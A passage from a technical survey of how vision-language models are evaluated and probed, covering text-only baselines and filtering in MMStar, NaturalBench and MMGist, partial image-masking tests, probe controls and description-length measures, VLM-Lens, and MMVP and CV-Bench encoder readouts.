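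A question can be labelled correctly and still be answerable without the image. To build MMStar, the researchers started with 22,401 questions from six suites. They put each question to eight language models without the image and kept it if no more than two answered correctly, which left 11,607. This removed questions that need only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", and questions that contain their answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?". It also removed some that the models may have memorised during training. Three experts then selected 1,500 questions whose answers depend on the image. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), 424 of these come from SEED-Bench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA.

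The filter also discards some good questions by chance. If eight models guess independently among four options, three or more will be right 32% of the time, which is enough to discard the question. The filter also lowers the eight models' scores on the surviving questions, because it keeps the ones they did badly on. If all eight were guessing, they would average about 16% on those questions instead of 25%.

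GPT-4 Turbo scored just 12.2% on the finished suite without images, as expected for one of the eight models used in the filtering. It probably also refused to answer some questions. Models that took no part in the filtering are a fairer check, and they scored close to chance, with Vicuna-7B at 24.7% and Qwen1.5-1.8B at 26.4%. But none of them had more than 13 billion parameters, so their scores don't show that a stronger model would also score near chance.

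MMStar's answers also follow patterns that a model could learn. *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that "yes" is the right answer to MMStar's yes-or-no questions three times as often as "no". In questions about colour, "white" and "black" are up to ten times as likely to be right as colours such as purple. To test how much such patterns help a model, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 without images on half the questions and answers in each of six suites, including MMStar. On the other half, it scored well above chance and sometimes matched a LLaVA-1.5 model they trained with the images.

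### One question, two images

*NaturalBench* avoids the need for a text-only filter by using a design much like Winoground's. Each item has two photographs and two questions. The answer to the first question is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, and the answers to the second question are the other way round. (Some items use multiple choice instead.)

A model earns the group mark only if all four answers are right. On yes-or-no items, a model that guesses each answer separately earns it 1/16 of the time. A blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question never earns it. GPT-3.5 stayed at chance on this measure even after training on half the suite.

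The researchers found difficult pairs by looking for photographs whose captions CLIP and BLIP-2, another VLM, had mixed up. ChatGPT wrote questions from the captions, and the researchers kept a question only if two annotators agreed on the answer for each photograph. The main English set has 7,600 questions. People scored above 90%, and GPT-4o, the best closed model in 2024, was more than 50 points behind. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs, because these pairs were selected from earlier models' mistakes.

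Pairing guarantees that a good score depends on the image, but it doesn't show how much of the image a model needs. It also requires new questions, and most published results use existing ones.

### MMGist's three filters

In June 2026, Yuan and colleagues filtered 23,250 questions from 18 suites using five small models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. They averaged 66.7% accuracy on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 59.7% and 41.2% on these suites without images, so the share of questions that language models can answer from text alone grows as the models improve.

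The researchers discarded a question if more than 50% of its 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the pool.

Asking eight times reduces the effect of lucky guesses compared with MMStar. If the five models guessed afresh among four options every time, a question would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing the 50% mark. If each model picked one option at random and kept it, the chance would be about 10%. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

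The 50% threshold is lenient. A four-option question that the inspectors answer correctly 45% of the time stays in, although chance is only 25%. Yuan and colleagues give no blind score for the finished suite, so it is unclear how much of it a text-only model could still answer.

The second filter removes questions so easy that they don't distinguish between current models. Twelve VLMs answered the questions with the images, and on 49.7% of the original pool their average accuracy was above 90%. Removing these from the questions that had passed the text-only filter left 8,831.

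The third filter looks for faulty questions. For 695 of the original questions, none of the 12 VLMs ever gave a correct answer. Manual checks found that 27.8% of these were defective because the official answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the marking program could not recognise a correct answer in a different form. To find more, the researchers flagged 5,477 questions using five rules, such as whether a majority of answers disagreed with the official one. Five VLMs judged each flagged question twice, seeing one another's first verdicts before the second round. If at least three called it faulty, human experts made the final decision. This removed another 1,569 questions and left 7,262.

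MMGist keeps 96.0% of ZeroBench, a very hard visual suite, but only 15.7% of MMMU. The average score of 27 models fell 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, averaging 66.8% across the seven skills.

The 20-point fall doesn't measure how much of the old scores came from text, because removing questions that nearly every model gets right lowers the average whether or not they require the image. A model that could answer a question from the text may also still use the image when it has one. The differences between skills are more suggestive. Scores for expert knowledge, which come from MMMU and its successor MMMU-Pro, fell from 72.9% to 40.3%, while those for visual logic fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%.

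The full pool gave misleading scores and took about three times as much computation, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as MMGist, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better, measured as the spread of the scores divided by their mean. Most of that gain comes from the lower mean. The gap between the top five and bottom five models grew by only a fifth, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

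### How to take a blind baseline

Both filters depend on what a model scores without the image, and this score varies with the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored higher when they sent the question as if an image were attached than when they told the model there was no image and asked it to guess. A filter that uses the guessing prompt will therefore keep too many questions that models can answer without the image.

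Training on a suite's questions raises the blind score further. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large suite about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, the model outperformed every leading VLM they tried on the held-out test questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A chance-level blind score from a model that was not trained on a suite's questions is therefore weak evidence that the suite has no shortcuts.

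Testing a VLM without the image can underestimate how many questions can be answered from the text alone, because the VLM may handle text-only questions worse than the language model it is built on. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, its language model, on exam questions that involve no images, and LLaVA consistently did worse.

The MMStar researchers found the opposite on suites of image questions, where VLMs without images often beat their language models. They treated this as a sign that the VLMs had seen test questions during training, and they proposed two measures. Let S_v be a VLM's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of its language model:

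multi-modal gain = S_v − S_wv

multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

Their most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. The difference, 17.9 points, is the leakage. But Mixtral answered without any worked examples. With two examples in the prompt, which reduce refusals and badly formatted answers, it scored 35.1%. That score would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points, so about half of the original 17.9 may be due to practice in answering such questions rather than to leaked questions.

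Refusals also inflate the gain. GPT-4V scored 57.1% on MMStar with images, a gain of 43.6 points, so it scored only 13.5% without them. Measured against the 24.6% expected from random choice, the gain is 32.5 points.

The blind score also depends on how the questions are written. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58–64% on three video suites with no visual input. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) varied the wording of its questions and included one version written directly from the image. Six open models scored about 1–9% without images, and 40–69% with the image on the easiest version.

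### Hiding parts of the image

Removing the whole image shows whether a score depends on it, but not which parts of the image matter. In May 2026, Lan and colleagues published a series of tests that remove only part of it. They tested seven open models, mostly on a sample of 300 POPE questions, 149 of which have the answer "yes".

They first deleted visual tokens at random from the output of the vision encoder and projector, before it reached the language model. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy, or roughly nine questions out of 300. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted, though a difference that small could be noise.

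When they then made the picture fully black, accuracy on POPE fell to 50–57%. With only the top half black, the models scored 85–89%, and with three quarters black, 76–81%. When the picture mixed 25% photograph with 75% random noise, accuracy ranged from 54% to 75%. On two other suites, MME and A-OKVQA, hiding three quarters of the picture also lowered scores much less than hiding all of it.

For the next tests, Lan and colleagues used photographs that contain the object in question. One program found the object and another traced its outline. The researchers then blacked out either the exact shape of the object or the whole rectangle around it. In a third version, an image-editing model replaced the object with an unrelated one and left the rest of the scene alone. 117 photographs remained after checks by hand. The table gives percentages on POPE, and its last four columns show how often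 the models still answered that the object was present.

| Model | Accuracy, full picture | Accuracy, three quarters black | "Yes", object visible | "Yes", shape blacked out | "Yes", rectangle blacked out | "Yes", object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 77 | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 | 78 | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 81 | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
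| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 80 | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 80 | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 76 | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 95 | 77 | 94 | 67 | 46 | Not reported |

To track how sure the models were of their answers, Lan and colleagues used the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no". They calculated this margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. On the 149 questions with the answer "yes", the mean margin was 4.56 with the original photographs, which corresponds to "yes" being about 96 times as likely as "no". It fell to 2.20 (9 times as likely) with the shape blacked out, 1.14 (3 times) with the rectangle blacked out and 1.05 after a swap. With a black picture it was −0.14, so the two answers were almost equally likely. Blacking out the shape lowered the margin in 86% of cases, far more often than it changed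 the answer.

Offering "unknown" as a third answer made little difference for most models. With 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, but the other five each chose it at most 16% of the time.

### Redundant tokens, scene context or language priors

Lan and colleagues conclude that VLMs do use images, but that good scores on these suites often don't require precise visual evidence. They consider three explanations for the stable scores: the visual tokens carry redundant information, the rest of the scene makes the object predictable, or the model produces a likely answer based on the text. Their tests support some of these explanations more than others.

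Redundancy explains well why deleting image tokens lowers scores so little. The encoder mixes information across patches, so the remaining tokens retain some information from the deleted ones. Random deletion also leaves tokens from all over the picture. LLaVA-1.5 would keep 144 of its 576, enough for a coarse view of the whole scene. Blacking out three quarters of the pixels before they reach the encoder removes both advantages, and it lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by 18 points each instead of three. The small loss from deleting tokens is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use the image.

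Measurements inside the encoder are also consistent with mixing. Lan and colleagues divided the image into 16 blocks and compared the vectors within and between blocks at every layer. In the deeper layers, vectors from different blocks became almost as similar as vectors from the same block. This doesn't show that local detail is lost, because small differences between similar vectors can still carry information.

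The 76–81% accuracy with three quarters of the picture black is less surprising given that half the questions are about objects that are absent whether or not the picture is covered. In the version of the test with "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models still answered 94–99% of the questions about absent objects correctly, but they found only 58–67% of the objects that were present. A careful person looking at the same quarter of the photograph might get similar results.

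Scene context probably accounts for most of the "yes" answers after masking. A black patch in the shape of a glove, at the end of a baseball player's arm, is good evidence of a glove, so even a perfect model would sometimes answer "yes". Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the "yes" rates by a further 10 to 31 points. This hides both the silhouette and some of the surroundings, and the tests cannot separate the two effects. Lan and colleagues also did not black out an equal area elsewhere in the photograph, a control that Vankadaru and DuTell used, so some of the drop may come simply from damaging the picture.

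The swap is the clearest test because "no" is the only correct answer after another object replaces the first. Rates of 27–63% are real failures, unless the photograph contains a second example of the object that the software missed. They are also much higher than the models' normal error rate. In the test with "unknown" as an option, models given the original photographs reported 1–12% of absent objects as present. A swapped photograph must therefore contain stronger hints of the object than an ordinary photograph without it, such as a hand posed to hold it or traces left by the editing.

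A pure language prior fits the POPE results worst. If the wording of the question were enough to produce a "yes", models would also say "yes" when shown a black picture. With "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models almost never did. Their accuracy of about 50% comes from answering correctly about the black picture, which contains none of the objects in question, while being scored against the original picture. They are not guessing, so a black picture is not a true blind baseline for POPE. A prior may still add to the effect of the scene, for instance by making a model more likely to report a glove when it sees a baseball field. The text plays a much larger part on AI2D and MMMU, where models that receive no picture answer more than half the questions correctly.

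## VLM-Lens: reading concepts from hidden states with trained classifiers

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a VLM missed something in the picture or encoded it but failed to use it. Probes can help distinguish these cases, but a high probe score may come from other information in the hidden states, as with the greyscale photographs, or from the wording of the question. VLM-Lens is a toolkit for probing many VLMs with the same code, and its first experiments show how hard it is to rule out these other sources of a high score.

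### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states contain the colour of a cup. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the property and collect labelled examples, such as 1,000 photographs of cups with their colours.
2. Run each photograph and a prompt through the model and record the hidden states at one layer.
3. Reduce the hidden states to one vector per photograph, by averaging over tokens or by picking one token.
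4. Train a classifier to predict the colour from the vector, without changing the model.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on photographs that it did not see in training.

A linear probe multiplies the vector h by a matrix W with one row per colour and adds a vector b:

z = Wh + b

Softmax turns the scores z into probabilities, as it does for a language model's next token. Training adjusts only W and b. A non-linear probe puts a layer of hidden units in between:

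z = W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe learn combinations that no weighted sum can express, such as "either red and round or blue and square".

The test photographs in step 5 should not be near copies of the training photographs. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, a 2026 study of hazard detection on building sites, used paired images for one of its probes and kept each pair together in either the training or the test data.

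### Choosing the tokens

Step 3 determines what a probe can find. If a question adds 24 text tokens to LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, the image gets 96% of the weight in a plain average. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) averages the image and text tokens separately, then averages the two results, so each has half the weight. A probe can still detect the question when its weight is small, because training can amplify a small but consistent difference.

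Averaging also removes the order of the patches. The average can show that the picture contains something red, but it can only show where it is if each vector encodes the location of its patch.

Leaving out the text tokens does not always remove the question's influence either. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) put the prompt before the image and used probes to predict, from an object's visual tokens, whether the prompt referred to that object. Probe accuracy started near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. With control prompts that did not set the task, it stayed at 50% throughout. The prompt had therefore changed the visual tokens. This can't happen when the question comes after the image in a model whose tokens attend only to earlier ones.

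### When the probe learns the task itself

A powerful probe with enough training data can learn a task even if the hidden states contain only the information needed to work out the answer, not the answer itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this ability with probes that read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech.

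For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the tag for verbs, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as a verb. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the only way to predict them is to identify the word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

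| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random fixed tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on the meaningless task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary.

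Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

Later work questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the control a simple memory exercise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task and had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, at 19.8. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite ranking. One possible reason is that the hidden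 states already identify each word, so a good control score need not come from the probe alone. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on one task than as an absolute measure of what a model encodes.

### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so the message is shorter when the probe is confident and correct.

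Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the message must also account for the training. In the online version, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ P(next block of labels | hidden states, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

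In a hypothetical case with 1,000 labels and four colours, each label takes 2 bits to encode without a probe. Suppose one probe gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples, so that each remaining label takes 0.152 bits. Encoding all the labels then takes 100 × 2 + 900 × 0.152, or about 337 bits. With another probe that reaches the same level only after 800 examples, it takes about 1,630 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the colour was much easier to extract in the first case.

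On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random fixed tags. The difference in online code length was far larger, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Comparisons by code length also depended less on the probe's design. Across ten designs tested on those word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

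### The VLM-Lens toolkit and its probes

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens to make hidden states easier to collect. VLM-Lens runs on PyTorch, a software library that lets a program attach a function called a hook to any layer of a model. When the model processes an input, the hook receives the layer's output, and VLM-Lens saves it in a database along with the prompt, the image path and the label. The user lists the model and layers in a short configuration file.

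VLM-Lens supports 16 base models and more than 30 variants, including CLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL. It stores only outputs, so it doesn't support gradient-based attribution methods. *Spectra* (2026), a later library by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, supports newer models such as Qwen3-VL but covers only four model families.

To demonstrate VLM-Lens, Sheta and colleagues used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, paired with questions about them. They sorted the questions into six sets by type of answer: colour, material, number, shape, size, and yes or no. They used 80% of each set for training and 20% for testing.

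For each question, VLM-Lens averaged the hidden states of all input tokens, from both the image and the question. Its probe had one hidden layer of 512 units. For a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, the probe's first layer alone has about 2.1 million weights, compared with 33,000 for a linear probe that distinguishes eight colours. As a control, VLM-Lens trained a second probe of the same design on randomly shuffled labels.

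VLM-Lens tested probes on the middle and last layers of eight models. The probes were almost perfect on many question sets for Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, especially at the last layer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the real probe was only slightly better than the control, though the difference was statistically significant in most cases. Colour was the easiest property, with real probes well ahead of the controls in every model and layer tested. Probes on Qwen2-VL, MiniCPM-o and InternVL also did well on material, number and shape.

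Statistical significance means little here if the test sets are large. The team's data page, *A collection of datasets supported by the toolkit vlm-lens*, lists a CLEVR set with about 150,000 rows. If the experiment used all of them, each question set would average around 5,000 test items, enough to make a gap of two percentage points significant.

### Colour words in the wrong colour

In the Stroop test, people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Sheta and colleagues made similar images with three conflicting colours, such as the word "white" in yellow letters on a blue background. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B these images with a deliberately vague prompt that asked for the colour in one word.

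In this experiment, the researchers collected reference images of basic colours from Google Images, ran them through the model, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the resulting vectors varied most. They then compared each Stroop image with the references along those directions, using cosine similarity rather than a trained classifier. If the model encodes the background colour, an image with a blue background should be closer to the blue references than to the others.

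The vectors reflected all three colours. The background colour had the strongest effect, followed by the colour the word names and then the colour of its letters. The background's strong effect is unsurprising, since it fills most of the picture. It is more interesting that the word's meaning had a stronger effect than the colour of its letters, because the model has to read the word to get a colour from its meaning.

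Sheta and colleagues also found that the colours separated clearly only when they kept enough components, and concluded that colour does not lie along a single direction. The evidence for this is weak, because many distinct colours would be hard to separate along one line in any case, and the main directions of variation may reflect other differences between the reference images. The experiment also compares vectors rather than answers, so it doesn't show which of the three colours the model would name.

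### What shuffled labels can detect

Sheta and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their shuffled-label control, but it tests something different from Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Those tags follow a fixed rule, so a probe that learns the rule in training can apply it to new sentences. Because shuffled labels follow no rule, memorising them in training doesn't help a probe with new items, however many hidden units it has. Its test accuracy should stay near what it could get by guessing from the answer frequencies.

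Shuffling therefore provides a measured chance level, which is useful when some answers are more common than others. If the real probe beats that level, the averaged vector contains something that helps predict the answer. But the comparison doesn't measure how much of the task the probe learned by itself, a serious gap for a probe with 512 hidden units. A linear probe or a description-length measurement would have addressed this better. The two kinds of control are easy to confuse; for example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which fits both.

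*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both controls on text-only models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only their position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label and tests whether the probe can recover the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and success. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

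A similar shuffle would suit VLM-Lens, with answers swapped only among questions of the same form. A probe that relied on the form of the question would then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### How much the question gives away

Sheta and colleagues report no question-only baseline, although every averaged vector includes the question's tokens. To show where this matters, the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a small text-only network in earlier work on CLEVR. The figures for colour, material, size and shape come from *CLEVR* (2016), which introduced the dataset, and the rest come from *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017).

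| Question | Most common answer for the question type | Text-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | about 12.5 | about 12.5 |
| Material or size | about 50 | about 50 |
| Shape | about 33 | about 33 |
| Number | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Yes or no: does such an object exist? | 50.2 | 61.1 |
| Yes or no: comparing two numbers | 51.0 | 69.8 |
| Yes or no: comparing two attributes | 51.3 | 51.8 |

The question gives a probe little help in predicting colour, material, size or shape, so it can't explain the near-perfect scores on those sets. On the number and yes-or-no sets, a probe could beat the shuffled control by several points without any information from the picture.

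*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Zhang and colleagues probed five versions of a VLM for the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. At the position where the model produces its answer, the probes scored 49–69%, more than 25 points above a control with random labels. But probes on the averaged question tokens scored 44–62%, only 3 to 15 points lower. These tokens may also have picked up information from the image, so they are not a true blind baseline. Always choosing option A would score 37%, above the stated chance level of 25%, because A is correct for 71 of the 191 questions.

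The CLEVR questions also make low probe scores hard to interpret. One question asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as "the big brown thing". To answer it, a model has to find the brown object, identify its material, find the matching cylinder and give that cylinder's colour. A probe that receives only an average of the hidden states is unlikely to do all this itself, so a near-perfect score is good evidence that the model has already worked out the answer. But LLaVA-1.5 may encode the colour of every object and still fail to pick out the right one, so its low scores don't show that it lacks what Sheta and colleagues call "primitive concepts".

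### Probing every layer in driving scenes

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these problems. It used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, how many traffic barrels there are, which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which way a bicycle is facing. Every image in a set came with the same question, so the wording could not reveal the answer.

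Linear probes were trained on every layer of the vision encoder, the projector's output and every layer of the language model, in six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters each. The test images came from simulated towns that the probes had not seen in training. In the language model, the probes received the average of the visual tokens alongside the hidden state of the last token, from which the model produces the answer.

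For concepts that involve direction, the researchers also averaged the left and right sides of the picture separately. With a single average, probes on the vision encoder were close to chance at identifying the truck's active blinker. With separate averages, the probes closed about 85% of the gap between chance and a perfect score in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL, for a truck five metres away. The encoder had kept the information in the arrangement of its patches, which a single average destroys. VLM-Lens averages over all tokens, so it would also lose this information.

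In the middle of the language model, the blinker became readable even from the single average and the last token. At short distances, the score rose from roughly 10% to 90% of the way to perfect within one or two layers. The score for a pedestrian's walking direction showed no such jump. Distance affected the scores for every concept. Probes detected a nearby pedestrian almost perfectly from the middle to late layers of the encoder onwards, but did worse at 30 to 50 metres.

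Theodoridis and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for InternVL3.5-2B with the object five metres away. Chance accuracy is 20% for the number of barrels and 50% for the other questions. The language-model probes in this comparison used only the last token.

| Question | Model's answer | Probe, end of vision encoder | Probe, end of language model |
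|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 87.0 | 98.1 | 94.8 |
| How many barrels? | 74.2 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| Which blinker is on? | 50.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50.0 | 70.1 | 79.0 |

InternVL3.5 did no better than chance on the blinker questions, even though a linear probe could read the answer from its last hidden state with 99.9% accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B had the same probe accuracy and answered every blinker question correctly.

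Two further checks suggest that the probes learned more than quirks of the simulator. Probes trained on simulated pedestrians detected real ones in street photographs with 82–98% accuracy. Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states also usually changed the models' descriptions in the intended way, for example by removing a pedestrian. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the added direction worked at any of several strengths, and they did not report a comparison with random directions, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

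## MMVP and CV-Bench: comparing what the encoder holds with what the model answers

When a VLM gets a simple visual question wrong, the vision encoder may have left out the detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. InternVL3.5's wrong answers about the truck's blinkers were clearly a failure to use information, because a probe could recover the right answer from the model's last hidden state. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about which failure is more common. The answer affects whether developers should improve the encoder or how the language model uses the encoder's output.

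### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP) from images that CLIP barely distinguishes. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP but below 0.6 for DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. They then looked by eye for the difference between the images in each pair and wrote questions about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

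MMVP has 150 image pairs and 300 questions. A model receives one image at a time and gets a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing between two options gives 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

One would expect a score well below 25% if the encoder produced nearly the same vectors for both images, but a model that ignored the images would also score below chance, as on Winoground.

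Tong and colleagues had another reason to blame the encoder. They sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is weak evidence, because with nine data points a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93.

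*Eyes Wide Shut?* also changed the features that LLaVA receives. Replacing 75% of the CLIP features with DINOv2 features raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without lowering the instruction-following score.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the language model contributes to the errors. With DINOv2 features alone, LLaVA scored 13.4%, although MMVP's image pairs were chosen because DINOv2 separates them. LLaVA-1.5, which has a newer language model and different training but still uses CLIP, scored 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for LLaVA at the same image resolution. It also scored 85.9% on POPE, compared with 50.1% for LLaVA. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" on POPE, which probably explains part of its low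 MMVP score too.

A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two image vectors does not show that a detail is missing, because the vectors are still about 18 degrees apart and that difference could encode the detail. The similarity also compares only one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives a vector for every patch.

### Reading the answer from the encoder

CV-Bench, another suite from 2024, turns four standard computer-vision tasks into multiple-choice questions. Models count objects, judge how two objects are arranged, and choose which of two objects is closer to the camera (depth order) or to a third object (distance). The depth and distance tasks use 600 photographs each. Researchers have used CV-Bench to compare encoders by attaching each one to a language model and ranking the resulting VLMs. VLMs whose encoders were trained with captions, such as CLIP, rank above those that use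 DINOv2.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) checked this approach by also reading answers directly from the encoders. They used the depth order task from CV-Bench, four tasks from BLINK (problems that people solve at a glance) and one from MOCHI (recognising objects from different viewpoints). They tested four encoders and connected each to the language model Vicuna with a trained projector. The encoders stayed frozen, so the full model received exactly the features that the readout used.

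The readout differed by task:

- Three tasks show a dot in one image and ask which of four dots in a second image corresponds to it. The readout compares the patch vector at the first dot with those at the other four and picks the most similar. The matching points may be the same spot in a scene (low-level matching), the same part of two objects (semantic correspondence) or parts with the same function (object affordance).
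- For depth order, the researchers trained a small network on indoor photographs to predict a depth map from the encoder's features, then compared the average depth inside the two marked boxes.
- For 3D object awareness, the readout picks the image whose summary vector is least similar to the others.
- For art style, it compares statistics of the patch features and picks the image whose statistics are closest to the reference.

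The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four encoders.

| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Art style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| 3D object awareness | 25–33 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Depth order | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
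| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The full models scored 15 to 45 points lower than the readouts, and on every task they were within seven points of their own scores with a blank image. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks but never produced the best full model, so a VLM's score is a poor guide to the quality of its encoder. But SigLIP's readout scored 24.8% on object affordance, which is no better than chance, so on that task there was no measurable information for its language model to use.

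These models were also unusually weak. Fu and colleagues trained only the projector, so the language model never adapted to images. They found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder with the rest of the model.

By late 2026, the drop on depth order had disappeared in some small open models. *CueClash* reports that Qwen3-VL-4B answered 95.8% of CV-Bench's depth questions correctly, more than the best encoder readout in the earlier study (88.7%). But a model can score high on this task without knowing much about depth, because always choosing the object whose box is lower in the photograph is right 85.3% of the time, about the same as the average encoder readout. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 95–98%, and 60–82% of their errors fell on the 88 photographs where this rule fails.

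### Locating the loss

Fu and colleagues looked for the cause in the visual tokens, the prompt and the language model. They applied their readouts to the visual tokens after the projector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy mostly held up, apart from a few sharp drops in the final layer, so the visual tokens still contain the information the readouts use. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the best features inside the language model match points across images better than the features it receives.

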